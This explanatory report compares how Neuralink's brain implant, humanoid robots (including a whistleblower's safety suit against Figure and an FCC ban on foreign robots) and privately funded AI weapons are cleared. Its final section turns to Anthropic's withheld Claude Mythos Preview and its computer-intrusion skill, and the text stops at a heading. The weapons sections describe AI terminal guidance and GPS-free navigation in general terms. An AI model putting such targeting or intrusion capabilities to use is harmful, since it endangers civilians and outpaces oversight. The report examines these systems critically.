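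Figure said it had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. Gruendel says the company told him on 2 September 2025 that the reason was a change in business direction, and that he had received a raise and a good review a few weeks earlier. If documents confirm his account, they would strengthen his claim of retaliation but would not prove that the robots were dangerous. Figure's lawyers may point out that he publicly praised the company's "safety-forward approach" in June 2025, though his post was mainly about its battery.

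As of late November 2025, Figure had not yet answered the complaint in court, and no judge or jury had weighed the evidence. The physical claims should be easy to test by checking for force measurements and incident records. Many ordinary factory robots could also crack a skull, so strength alone is little proof that a robot is unsafe. Factories keep such machines behind fences or slow them down near people. Homes don't have these fences, and Gruendel says Figure's robots could not reliably sense whether someone was nearby.

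### A permission that depends on where a robot is made

On 28 July 2026 the FCC added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment it considers a threat to national security. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) explains that listed equipment cannot receive the authorisation it needs for sale. The government's reasons were that foreign robots could collect data on Americans, that attackers could hijack them remotely, and that the country should not depend on foreign suppliers.

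The rule covers humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many household robots. According to *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, a covered robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator, weighs more than 4.4 pounds, and has a sensor, a data connection and controlling software. Medical devices and fixed industrial robots are exempt.

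A robot counts as foreign unless it is made in the United States and American parts make up more than 65 per cent of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75 per cent in 2029. A humanoid assembled in Texas from $40,000 worth of parts is foreign if $24,000 worth, or 60 per cent, are American. If $27,000 worth, or 67.5 per cent, are American, it is domestic until the end of 2028 and foreign after that. The company's nationality makes no difference, and neither does the country where the robot was designed or its software was written.

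Makers of foreign robots can ask the Department of War, as the defence department now calls itself, for conditional approval. They must apply by 1 January 2028, and the form includes questions about how many people they will hire and how much factory space they will add in the United States. As Sidley observes, the process is industrial policy as well as a security review.

Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that the rule names no country but that most people think it targets China. About 15,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Two Chinese companies, Unitree and AGIBOT, each shipped more than 5,000, while Tesla and Figure each shipped a few hundred at most, according to figures from research firm Omdia in CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products*. Reuters' *Trump administration bans Chinese humanoid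 robots* (2026) cited sources who expected the FCC to exempt many suppliers from other countries.

The ban applies only to new models. Owners can keep their robots, and companies can still sell models the FCC has already authorised, though it can withdraw those authorisations. The FCC had to waive its own rules so manufacturers could still send security updates to older robots. Quartz (2026) reported that sales to the federal government are exempt. The FCC does not normally authorise the government's own equipment, and agencies have separate purchasing rules.

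Some of the risks are real. The government's evidence included a flaw discovered in 2026 that exposed camera images and floor plans from thousands of household robots. But an American-made robot can have the same flaw and still pass, because the test is based on the cost of its parts. The rule also doesn't address the hazards in Gruendel's complaint. It requires conditional approval for a Chinese humanoid that has never hurt anyone but not for an American one that has punched a refrigerator. The United States therefore has a form of clearance for humanoids, but it doesn't assess the risks they pose to people around them.

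### From animals to a first human trial

Neuralink, which Musk co-founded in 2016, makes a brain implant called the N1. A surgical robot, the R1, inserts 64 threads thinner than a hair into the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry 1,024 electrodes, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). When a paralysed person tries to move a hand, the electrodes pick up the firing pattern of nearby nerve cells, and software translates it into computer commands. A simple decoder multiplies the firing rate at each electrode by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a cursor's speed in each direction.

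US law puts permanent brain implants in the highest-risk class of medical devices. A company can begin testing an implant on animals without FDA permission, but it must follow rules on animal welfare and laboratory records. These tests need to show, among other things, that the materials do not poison tissue, that the battery does not overheat and that surgeons can remove the device. Neuralink tested its implant on monkeys.

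Before the first human operation, the company must apply for an investigational device exemption, which lets it use an unapproved device in a trial. The FDA has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the trial and watch over participants' interests.

The FDA rejected an earlier application from Neuralink on safety grounds, according to Lrytas' *Elono Musko kompanija gavo teisę atlikti pirmuosius smegenų implantų bandymus su žmonėmis* (2023), which cited the BBC. Company employees told Reuters about the refusal and said the agency's concerns in early 2022 included the lithium battery, the possibility that the threads would move inside the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. Neither the FDA nor Neuralink had announced the refusal.

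In May 2023 Neuralink said that it had received permission to study its brain implant in humans. In STAT's *Neuralink can now study its brain implant in humans* (2023), an FDA spokesperson said the agency "acknowledges and understands that Neuralink has announced" the approval. The odd wording reflects FDA rules, which generally forbid the agency to reveal that such an application exists until the company has made it public. A regulator can therefore know much more about an experimental implant than the public, which knows only what the company has announced.

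The FDA kept checking Neuralink's work after giving permission. In June 2023, a month after the announcement, its inspectors visited the company's animal laboratory in California and found problems with record-keeping, including missing calibration records for some instruments. Nobody has shown that these faults changed the results of the animal studies.

Neuralink began recruiting in September 2023, after an ethics board and a hospital approved the study. Its *PRIME Study Brochure* (2023) told volunteers that the study would evaluate safety and "initial effectiveness", and that the devices were not for sale. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed, received the first implant in January 2024.

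Within weeks, some of the threads in Arbaugh's brain pulled back, and fewer electrodes could record useful signals. Neuralink changed how its software processed the signals and reported that his control of the computer improved. It told the public about the problem in May 2024, about three months after the operation. In a trial of this kind, a company has ten working days to tell the FDA about a serious harm it had not anticipated, but it has no general duty to tell the public. According to Reuters, Neuralink already knew from animal tests that the threads might retract, and so did the FDA. If so, the agency accepted a known risk, and the ten-day rule may not have applied.

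### From a pivotal trial to a sale

On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced FDA approval for LINK, a pivotal trial, which collects the evidence a company needs to sell a device. The company called it the first such trial in the United States for an implantable brain-computer interface. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reported that more than 30 people had received Neuralink's implants by then. They were in early studies in the United States, Canada and Britain that mainly tested whether the device worked and what could go wrong.

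The new trial is for American adults with severe paralysis from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling voluntary movement. According to unwire.hk's *Neuralink 腦機試驗獲批 首評估「漸凍症」患者長用操控電腦* (2026), participants must have little or no use of their hands and a reliable carer, and should expect to commit about 24 months. The trial will test whether they can control devices by thought, whether this makes them more independent, and whether the implant remains safe. Neuralink did not announce how many people would take part or which hospitals would treat them.

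If the trial succeeds, Neuralink must apply for premarket approval and show reasonable assurance that the implant is safe and effective for its stated use. The FDA may need 12 to 18 months to review a new brain implant, according to an estimate from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, a US advisory body, cited by unwire.hk. If the first participant joined in early 2027 and Neuralink waited for every participant to finish 24 months, it could not apply before 2029, and approval would probably come in 2030 or later. An application based on earlier results would be faster.

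After approval, the company still needs the FDA's agreement for changes that affect safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has approved a plan for them in advance. Figure can retrain Helix and send the new version to every robot it has sold without US government permission.

The level of scrutiny depends on what a device is for and how long it stays in the body. Precision Neuroscience, a competitor of Neuralink, has an electrode array that lies on the surface of the brain and has 1,024 electrodes, as many as Neuralink's. The FDA cleared it for use of up to 30 days, mainly so that surgeons can map brain activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Faces New FDA-Approved Rival In Precision Neuroscience*. Precision was able to take an easier route, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

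Neuralink's lead over its competitors is smaller than its fame suggests. A neurotechnology strategist told STAT in 2023 that the company was "almost two decades behind" others in putting a device into a person. In June 2026, Paradromics, a competitor, announced its first implant in an FDA-approved early study. TechRadar's *Neuralink just got FDA approval to a launch a trial* reports that a brain implant that helps people with impaired movement to control a robotic glove is already on sale in China. That implant works differently from Neuralink's N1, so its earlier sale doesn't mean that it is better.

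### Treatment, enhancement and Merge Labs

Musk has spoken of implants that would help people learn languages or exchange thoughts, though Fortune (2023) noted that he had always said treating brain injuries would come first. Contrary Research, which profiles companies for investors, says Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for cognitive or physical enhancement once the technology has proved safe.

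A company cannot avoid FDA regulation by calling its implant an enhancement. The legal definition of a device covers products intended to treat disease and products intended to affect "the structure or any function of the body", so it would include an implant that improved a healthy person's memory.

Approval for healthy users would be much harder to get, though. The FDA weighs a device's probable benefit against its risks. For someone who can no longer move or speak, control of a computer may justify brain surgery. A healthy person runs much the same risk of bleeding or infection and might gain only slightly faster typing.

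The line between treatment and enhancement depends on the user as well as the machine. One participant in Neuralink's trials, a man paralysed by a spinal injury, has used his implant to drive cars and fly aircraft in the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. For him, this restores an ability he had lost. If a later version let him play faster than a healthy person with a controller, it would still be a treatment in the FDA's terms, but it would also give him an ability that healthy people might want.

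Healthy people might be able to get a brain implant for enhancement without a separate FDA approval. Once the FDA has approved a device for one purpose, doctors can generally use it for others, although the company may not promote those uses. The agency can attach conditions to the sale of a high-risk implant, such as special training for surgeons. Insurers would be unlikely to pay for an operation on a healthy person, and many surgeons would refuse to perform it. Even so, the first legal brain enhancements could come from a device that the FDA approved only for paralysis.

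Under guidance it revised in January 2026, the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against "general wellness" products, which must be low-risk and make only general claims, such as claims about relaxation, sleep or concentration. A headband that measures brain waves to help its owner meditate could qualify, but a brain implant cannot, because the FDA does not consider implanted products low-risk.

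#### Merge Labs

Merge Labs may end up making a device that falls between a headband and an implant, where it is arguable which approval rules apply. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, is one of its founders. The company announced in January 2026 that it had raised $252 million, with OpenAI as the largest backer. Neuralink raised $650 million in a single round in 2025, GDN Online reported.

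Merge Labs wants to connect brains and computers without placing electrodes in brain tissue. It said it would use molecules to connect with nerve cells and ultrasound to carry information. In its announcement, the company did not name a first product, a disease to treat or a date for a human trial, and it did not explain how the molecules would get into the brain.

Those details determine which rules apply. If Merge Labs had to deliver a gene or a drug to make nerve cells respond to ultrasound, it would need FDA permission for a trial even if it implanted no hardware. An ultrasound helmet used alone might look more like a wellness product, but the wellness exception covers only low-risk products, and a device that changes brain activity from outside may not qualify. The company does not have to tell the public which approach it has chosen while it works on cells and animals. It must tell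 the FDA before it tests a high-risk device on people in the United States.

### What the comparison can and cannot show

| Event | Humanoid, United States | Humanoid, EU from January 2027 | Permanent brain implant, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work before outsiders are involved | No safety approval; workplace rules protect staff | Safety duties also cover a machine the maker puts into service for itself | No FDA permission for animal work |
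| First use on or near members of the public | No safety approval | The maker's declaration; sometimes an outside assessment | FDA permission and an ethics board's consent |
| Sale | FCC authorisation, which depends on radio performance and place of production | As for first use | Premarket approval by the FDA |
| Major software change | The maker decides | A new assessment if the change affects safety | The FDA's agreement, sometimes in advance |
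| Serious injury | Reports to workplace or consumer safety agencies | Reports to national authorities | Report to the FDA |

Whether a product needs official clearance depends on its legal category, not on who funds it. Neuralink belongs to one of the world's richest men, yet it had to wait more than a year for clearance after a refusal. Legislators mostly settled the categories before Neuralink's implant or today's humanoid robots existed. Congress introduced premarket approval for high-risk medical devices in 1976, after the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, had injured thousands of women. Humanoid robots have not been involved in a comparable disaster.

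Clearance also produces information, but mostly for officials. The FDA knew about the refusal, the animal data and probably the risk to the threads before the public did. By contrast, no official may have seen an impact test of the Figure robots when Gruendel sued. Outsiders learned of problems at both companies mainly from employees or the companies.

None of this proves that the FDA's process made Neuralink's implant safer. There is no similar implant that went ahead without clearance to compare it with, and 30 patients are too few to reveal a rare complication. Injuries from implants and humanoid robots cannot be compared either, because there is no public register of accidents with humanoids.

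The hazards also differ too much for one approval system to serve as a model for the other. A brain implant endangers one patient, who has agreed to it but cannot simply take it off. A humanoid robot can hurt a visitor or a child who never agreed to the risk, but its owner can usually switch it off, and its maker can recall it. Delay also does much more harm to patients waiting for an implant than to families waiting for a robot to do housework. Most people with ALS die within two to five years of their first symptoms, so many cannot wait for a two-year trial followed by an 18-month review.

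## AI weapons developed with private money

A US company can design an attack drone without any official agreeing that the armed forces need one. Federal law requires arms makers to register with the State Department, and other rules cover test flights, explosives and exports, but none of these requirements determines whether anyone should build the weapon.

In the past, companies seldom risked their own money developing large weapons, because the only likely buyer was a defense ministry, which normally paid for development. Northrop, an American aircraft maker, spent about $1.2 billion of its own money on the F-20 fighter jet, sold none and gave up in 1986. An attack drone costs far less to develop, so a rich individual or a venture fund can now pay for one.

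### What changes when the company builds first

When a ministry orders a weapon, its staff set the weapon's requirements before engineers start work. If a company builds a weapon before a ministry orders it, some of the usual checks happen later and others don't happen at all.

| Check | A ministry orders the weapon | A company builds it first |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding that forces need it | Military staff, before work starts | The company, which then looks for a buyer |
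| Legislators' control of the money | Before development | Only before a purchase |
| Trials | The ministry sets them and watches | The company runs its own until a buyer asks for more |
| Senior US review of autonomous weapons | Before development and again before use | Usually only before use |
| Legal review by the state | Can begin with the design | Begins when a state considers adopting the weapon |
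| Export licence | Before a foreign sale | Often before the first realistic test, if that takes place abroad |

Taxpayers lose nothing if a privately funded weapon fails, but a government check that comes late is usually weaker. A finished drone is harder to change than a drawing, and it may already have a factory behind it and soldiers asking for more. A defense ministry in peacetime can still refuse such a weapon or take two years to test it, but Ukraine's wartime ministry could not wait that long.

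### Eric Schmidt's drone venture

In August 2023, Eric Schmidt set up a company, without announcing it, to build AI-guided attack drones for Ukraine. He had run Google for a decade, led the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 to 2020, and chaired the commission that urged the US government to double its AI research spending every year.

Forbes revealed the company in January 2024. The report, reprinted in UAS Vision's *Eric Schmidt’s Secret ‘White Stork’ Project Aims to Build AI Combat Drones*, relied partly on public records. Delaware filings showed that Swift Beat Holdings had become White Stork Group in September 2023. Delaware does not require companies to name their owners publicly, but Estonia does, and records there listed Schmidt as the sole beneficial owner of Volya Robotics, an Estonian holding company for Swift Beat. Swift Beat had also registered a website for Aurelian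 Industries, using a White Stork email address and the phone number of an IT manager at Hillspire, Schmidt's family office. Its street address matched that of the Schmidt family's charitable foundation.

As with Clearview AI, quite a few insiders already knew about White Stork. Six people told Forbes that it was an open secret among drone makers, and Schmidt had toured factories and test ranges in Ukraine. In July 2023 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the "kamikaze" drone, which destroys itself as it hits its target, was perhaps the most important kind. In January 2024 he argued in Foreign Affairs that Ukraine needed better ways to cope with Russian jamming. But he did not disclose in either article that he was developing a product for this purpose.

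After the first report, the venture renamed itself Project Eagle. Forbes published a second story in June 2024, reprinted by UAS Vision as *Eric Schmidt is Secretly Testing AI Military Drones*. Neighbours had seen people flying small drones from the courtyard of Hillspire's offices in Menlo Park, California, between houses, restaurants and a railway station. In Ukraine, the team was testing prototypes with the defence ministry and had demonstrated them to a drone regiment. It had hired at least a dozen people from Apple, SpaceX, Google, federal agencies and Schmidt's own philanthropic organisation. Two of its engineers had also set up another company, Merops, whose stated purpose was "aerospace engineering research and development".

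By then Schmidt had begun to talk about the business. In a Stanford lecture that became public in August 2024, he said the war had made him a "licensed arms dealer" (DroneXL, 2024). OECD's *Ex-Google CEO's White Stork develops AI-powered attack drones for Ukraine* (2024), an AI-generated summary of press coverage, names the roboticist Sebastian Thrun as co-founder, whereas Forbes called him an adviser. The Swift Beat name was in use again by July 2025, when President Volodymyr Zelensky of Ukraine announced an agreement for Swift Beat to supply hundreds of thousands of drones.

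#### How the Bumblebee finds its target

C. J. Chivers of the New York Times has written the fullest account of the drones themselves, after 18 months of reporting from Ukrainian front lines, workshops and test ranges. DroneXL, a trade publication, summarised his investigation when it appeared around the start of 2026.

A pilot normally steers an attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. The radio link is most likely to break in the last seconds, when the drone flies low and close to the enemy's jammers. "Terminal guidance" is meant to solve this problem. The pilot marks a target on the screen, and software on the drone follows that patch of the picture from frame to frame and steers towards it until impact. On the way to the target, the Bumblebee, Schmidt's four-rotor attack drone, can navigate without GPS by comparing successive camera images with readings from its motion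 sensors to work out how far it has moved. Its software also picks out soldiers, bunkers and vehicles on the pilot's screen, sometimes before the pilot has noticed them.

#### The 70 per cent claim

Chivers obtained a sales pamphlet that gives the Bumblebee a direct-hit rate of more than 70 per cent with autonomous terminal guidance. Nobody has published the records behind this number. DroneXL presents it as an established result near the top of its summary and mentions the pamphlet only later.

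A drone's hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of launches or of attacks. If 100 drones take off, 30 crash or turn back before they find a target, and 50 of the remaining 70 hit, the hit rate is 50 per cent of launches but 71 per cent of attacks. A direct hit also may not destroy the target. In April 2025 a Bumblebee struck a Russian armoured vehicle fitted with anti-drone protection, and the vehicle kept moving until a second Bumblebee hit it.

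The developers should have had enough data to support or correct the hit-rate figure. Bumblebees had flown more than 1,000 combat missions by spring 2025, and a 70 per cent hit rate over 1,000 attempts would have a margin of error of about three percentage points from chance alone.

The best independent evidence that the Bumblebee resists jamming comes from Russian analysts. A Russian technical centre examined a Bumblebee that had come down and concluded that it could operate "in total radio silence". A month later another Russian analyst, Aleksandr Lyubimov, wrote that there were no effective countermeasures and that he expected none soon. Russian analysts have no reason to advertise an American drone, though they might exaggerate a threat to win money for defences. Their findings do not include a hit rate, and reports of individual strikes can't be used to estimate one, because people tend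 to describe the attacks that worked.

Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small piloted attack drones failed to reach their targets. If the Bumblebee hit its target on 70 per cent of launches, it would succeed roughly two to three and a half times as often. That is plausible for a drone that keeps going after its radio link fails, but the 70 per cent figure is still the seller's claim.

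Schmidt's venture also makes the Hornet, a fixed-wing attack drone with an advertised range of more than 90 miles, and the Merops, an interceptor for the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, a Ukrainian minister, reported hit rates for Merops "as high as 95%", which describes the best results rather than the average. The figure is somewhat more credible because Fedorov speaks for a customer and not the seller, although he has also publicly called Schmidt "a legend".

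### Foundation's humanoid soldier

Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, originally planned to build robots for factories, warehouses and eventually homes. Sankaet Pathak, Mike LeBlanc and the venture capitalist Arjun Sethi founded it in April 2024. In its first pitch to investors, the company claimed that General Motors had agreed to invest and was planning a $300 million order. General Motors called such claims "fabricated", and LeBlanc said he was embarrassed by the document, according to NECN's *Robotics startup cofounded by Synapse CEO is raising funds with exaggerated claims*.

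In late 2024 Foundation bought a small Florida company, Boardwalk Robotics, and turned its humanoid into the Phantom MK-1. Eric Trump, a son of President Donald Trump, invested in Foundation in early 2026 and became its chief strategy adviser that March. By then the company was presenting the Phantom as a future soldier. In a BBC report carried by Hiru News, Pathak said the company plans to give the next version, the MK-2, wrists that help it fire weapons.

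#### The Pentagon contracts

In April, Eric Trump and Pathak promoted a $24 million Pentagon deal on television. The sum covers several contracts, and Foundation did not win all of them. IBTimes UK's *Eric Trump-Backed Military Robot Startup Touted $24M Pentagon Deal*, drawing on CNBC and WIRED, reported that Boardwalk had secured several before the takeover and that others came through a research partner, the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition. Fox Business' *Eric Trump-backed robot startup lands $24M Pentagon deal to compete with China* described the deal as a single contract that Foundation had recently secured.

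The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president’s son* lists an inherited Air Force award worth about $1.8 million and other agreements that paid for tests of humanoids in "breaching", or forcing a way into a building. The Air Force award came from a federal programme that funds early research at small firms and lets agencies give them follow-on work without a new competition. Taxpayers therefore probably paid for some of the research behind the Phantom, even though private investors own the company.

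LeBlanc has since given a higher total of more than $70 million for Foundation and the company it bought, but nobody has confirmed this figure independently. The total includes a key contract signed after Eric Trump joined, according to *FT*, The Insider's Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report.

#### Ten robots

Foundation once aimed to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026. In September, Pathak told the Wall Street Journal that the company had deployed around ten, and that many of its earlier aims had been "pretty ambitious". Its factory could make 300 to 500 a year, according to *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*, Hindustan Times' reprint of the interview. At that rate, 10,000 would take at least 20 years. In July, Pathak had told Reuters that a plant that could build 5,000 a year would open in October, according to CNA's *Eric Trump-backed Foundation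 partners with AMD to develop humanoid robots*.

Two Phantoms went to Ukraine in February 2026. Press reports said they did reconnaissance at the front, but Pathak described them moving objects. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* also reported that they mainly did logistical work in dangerous areas. The robots could carry about 20 kilograms, half the capacity the Wall Street Journal reported for the model. They were not waterproof, and their batteries ran down too quickly for large-scale use.

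In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Foundation was talking to Israel about supplying up to 1,000 Phantoms for the tunnels under Gaza. LeBlanc said he had met senior Israeli officers in September and taken an MK-1 into the tunnels. He claimed that the robots could find tripwires and disarm booby traps, and might later fight. Israel's defence ministry declined to comment, and no one has reported a signed contract. The Telegraph wrote that Israel was expected to buy the robots, at about $150,000 each. An order for 1,000 would cost about $150 million at that price, and would occupy the existing factory for at least two years.

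The BBC's visit in June gives reason to doubt that the MK-1 could do such work. Israel National News' *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* reports that the BBC's reporter found the robot on show had no internal battery, had a limited grip, and could not get up after a fall. Journalists from Time had already seen a Phantom fall several times, according to Defense Mirror's *American Humanoid Robots to Battle Russian Soldiers on Ukrainian Frontline*.

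Pathak, the chief executive, owns most of Foundation's shares and is its only director, so there is no other board member to question him. In 2025 he borrowed $4.6 million from the company, and public records show that a company of his bought a house in California for the same sum that October. On 30 October 2026, Foundation failed to pay its staff. Wilkins (2026), in *Eric Trump’s Robot Soldier Startup Fails to Pay Employees*, asked how such a well-connected weapons firm could have reached that point. Foundation's finances also matter to armies, because a robot needs spare parts and software updates for years after delivery.

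### EagleEye

Anduril, a much larger American defence company, makes EagleEye, a helmet-mounted system that shows soldiers maps, the positions of their comrades and drone video. When Anduril and Meta announced in May 2025 that they were developing military headsets together, they said they had paid for the work with private capital and no taxpayers' money. That is the companies' own account, and it covers only the early work. Anduril had already taken over the Army's existing headset programme from Microsoft, and in September 2025 the Army awarded Anduril about $159 million to develop prototypes for the successor. EagleEye is therefore a mixed case, because Anduril took the early risk but had good reason to expect the Army as a customer.

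### Which permissions apply

In the United States, a privately built weapon faces its strictest check when it is exported. A company needs government permission to send arms abroad, and usually also to share their technical plans with a foreigner, even inside the country. Schmidt's team therefore needed to consider export law before its first test in Ukraine, and it hired a former State Department official who had worked on arms-trade controls. Schmidt was probably referring to registration or licences of this kind when he called himself a licensed arms dealer. Licensing officials consider foreign policy, the buyer and the risk that the technology will leak, but they do not certify that the weapon hits its intended target. Foundation would need permission to send military Phantoms to Israel, and the government may also have to notify Congress of a sale that large.

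Aviation law covers the drones but not the Phantom. A company that flies a small drone in California must normally use a certified pilot, register the aircraft and keep it low and in sight. Federal law also forbids flying an armed drone without special authorisation. A company can comply with all these rules by flying unarmed prototypes while its engineers test software designed to find people. In Ukraine the armed forces control the airspace near the front, and a company that works with them can test its weapon on real targets.

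#### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use, although they can waive this requirement in an emergency.

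The directive binds the department and the armed services, but not Schmidt's companies, Foundation or any foreign army. If a company develops an autonomous weapon at its own expense, the Pentagon has no development decision to review, and its officials may not consider the weapon until a service wants to use it. If Ukraine is the only buyer, they may never consider it.

A weapon that attacks only the targets a person has chosen counts as semi-autonomous and is generally exempt from the senior review. Schmidt's engineers told Ukrainians that a person must designate the Bumblebee's target, so it is probably semi-autonomous. But the distinction can depend on a software setting. X-Drone, a Ukrainian company, has built quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person's approval. Pilots can call off an attack the software has chosen, but only while the radio link works. Chivers could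 not establish whether any of the drones had yet found and attacked a target on its own.

Even when a human makes the initial decision, the time between that decision and the explosion is growing. NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that could at first take over for the last 400 metres of an attack, and for the last 2,000 metres by its fifth software version, in summer 2025. At 100 kilometres an hour, those distances take about 14 and 72 seconds. A civilian can walk into the street in that time, and nobody can stop the drone if jamming has cut the link.

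#### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. Reviewers consider, for example, whether soldiers can aim the weapon at a particular military target and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. Ukraine has joined the protocol, but the United States and Israel have not. The Pentagon still reviews new weapons under its own rules. States rarely publish the results of their reviews.

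The state, not the manufacturer, has the duty to review a weapon. A company can spend years on a weapon before any government lawyer sees it, and it may design the tests that supply the lawyers' evidence. Frequent updates also make review harder. A review of NORDA's first version would have covered a weapon that flew itself only a fifth as far as its successor, and the protocol does not specify how large a software change must be to require a new review.

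### Arguments for and against building first

Speed is the builders' best argument. Schmidt's venture went from incorporation to more than 1,000 combat flights in under two years. Large US weapons programmes take about a decade to make their first delivery, though the comparison is slightly unfair because they include submarines and bombers. Russian jamming changes within weeks, and a small company that hears from pilots every day can respond before a ministry finishes writing its requirements.

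The builders also claim their weapons can save lives. LeBlanc says a robot could spare a soldier from kicking in a door without knowing whether a gunman is behind it. Pathak would send humanoids into a building to reach one target instead of bombing all of it. In Noema's *The Warfare Of The Future Is Already Here*, Schmidt argues that flying a $500 drone through a single window is far better than flattening a city block with artillery. He says trained operators have caused little collateral damage in the attacks he has seen.

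He is right about that choice, but cheap, precise weapons also make new attacks possible. In January 2025, short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in Ukraine than any other weapon, according to United Nations monitors. A drone with a camera can follow a single car or cyclist, targets on which no commander would have used a missile. Schmidt said at Stanford that AI weapons could make land invasions "essentially impossible". DroneXL notes that Richard Gatling made similar predictions about his machine gun in 1877.

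Pathak and Eric Trump say that China is building such robots and that America must keep up. China does lead in making humanoids, as the 2025 shipment figures showed. That is a reason for the United States to develop robots, perhaps quickly, but it is not evidence that the Phantom works. If an army buys a robot to keep up with a rival and the robot fails in a tunnel, the purchase helps the rival.

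Critics ask who would be responsible for a mistake. A commander may blame the software, the company may reply that the army chose to use it, and nobody may be able to explain the AI model's choice. AI researchers quoted by Defense Mirror called it unacceptable for lethal systems to "hallucinate" occasionally. The question of responsibility also applies to weapons that a ministry orders, but private development makes it harder to settle because the company holds the test records. A state whose contract doesn't guarantee access to those records may have to ask for them after something goes wrong.

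The New Republic's *The Horrifying, AI-Enhanced Future of War Is Here* accuses Schmidt of using the war in Ukraine as a laboratory for his own systems. He does gain experience there that he can sell elsewhere, but the arrangement is not simply exploitation, because Ukraine's government invited the help and needs the drones. Nazar Bigun, the physicist who founded NORDA, is uneasy about the results: "I think we created the monster."

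Conflicts of interest are easier to document. While Will Roper worked on Schmidt's project, he sat on the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board, which Schmidt had once led. Senator Elizabeth Warren has questioned whether Eric Trump's role helped Foundation win contracts. LeBlanc denies it, and Eric Trump's spokesman says he never introduced the company to a government agency, as IBTimes UK's *Israel Could Send Humanoid Robots Into Gaza's Tunnels* reported. Nobody has published evidence that he did. The conflict exists even without an introduction, because officials who work for the president know that his son owns part of the company.

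This problem is spreading as the Pentagon buys more from such firms. In September 2026, start-ups backed by Schmidt and by the Trump family won a Pentagon drone competition, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. Most of the entrants competing for $300 million in contracts had failed to build a drone without Chinese parts. Inspectors can at least check compliance with a ban on Chinese parts regardless of who owns the company. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, Turse (2026) argues that the defence secretary's plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command invite further conflicts of interest.

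### Whether any of these weapons is ahead of the armed forces

Armies have used self-guiding weapons for decades. The American Javelin missile, in service since 1996, homes in on an infrared image of a tank the soldier has selected, and Israel's Harpy drone can search for enemy radars and attack them without an operator. The Bumblebee advanced on these by putting image guidance and navigation without GPS into a small quadcopter. Based on the Russian evidence, it was among the most advanced jam-resistant drones of its size in early 2025.

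Other companies also supplied Ukrainian units. NORDA had provided more than 50,000 guidance modules and X-Drone more than 30,000 AI-assisted weapons, many of them with cheap computers that hobbyists also buy. The Ukrainian military helped to test Schmidt's drones and used them from early on, so his company's main customer never lacked any of its capabilities for long. Merops more plausibly fills a gap in other armies. NATO countries are deploying it on the alliance's eastern border, which suggests that they did not have enough cheap interceptors of their own.

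The Phantom is not ahead of the equipment armies already use for the work LeBlanc describes. No army is known to have a humanoid that can fight, and Foundation has not shown that it has one. The British Army has used remote-controlled tracked robots for bomb disposal since 1972, and unlike a humanoid, they do not have to stand up again after a fall.

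## When a company's system exceeds what the government has

Claude Mythos Preview is a better candidate than Eric Schmidt's drones or Foundation's humanoid, neither of which gave a company an ability that armies lacked for long. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but kept it from the general public because it was unusually good at breaking into computers. Spy agencies employ large staffs to do that, so the model raised the question of whether a private company had overtaken them, and what the US government could do about it.

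### Knowing, access and command

A government knows of a private capability if officials have learned that it exists and roughly what it can do. It has access if its own staff can run the system, to test it or to use it. It has command if it can force the company to act, for example by handing over, changing or withdrawing the system.

A government can have knowledge of a system, access to it or command over it without having all three. A ministry may subscribe to a chatbot and know nothing about the next version. The FDA knows a great deal about Neuralink's implant and can stop the trial, but it doesn't use the device. The US government had all three with the F-117 from the start because it had ordered the aircraft. Command can also be partial, since a government may be able to stop a company from supplying a product without being able to make the company supply it.

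In 2026 the US government learned of some private capabilities because companies chose to tell it. On 2 December, three federal cybersecurity bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds: AI firms disclosed 'recent discoveries' on cryptography*). One of them, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption. In their joint statement, the three bodies said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the move can still be urgent because a spy can store encrypted messages today and decode them years later.

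The companies had made these disclosures privately, and an official would not name them, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Confidential disclosure let the government warn others without publishing the weakness, but it depended on the companies coming forward.

### What Mythos Preview could do

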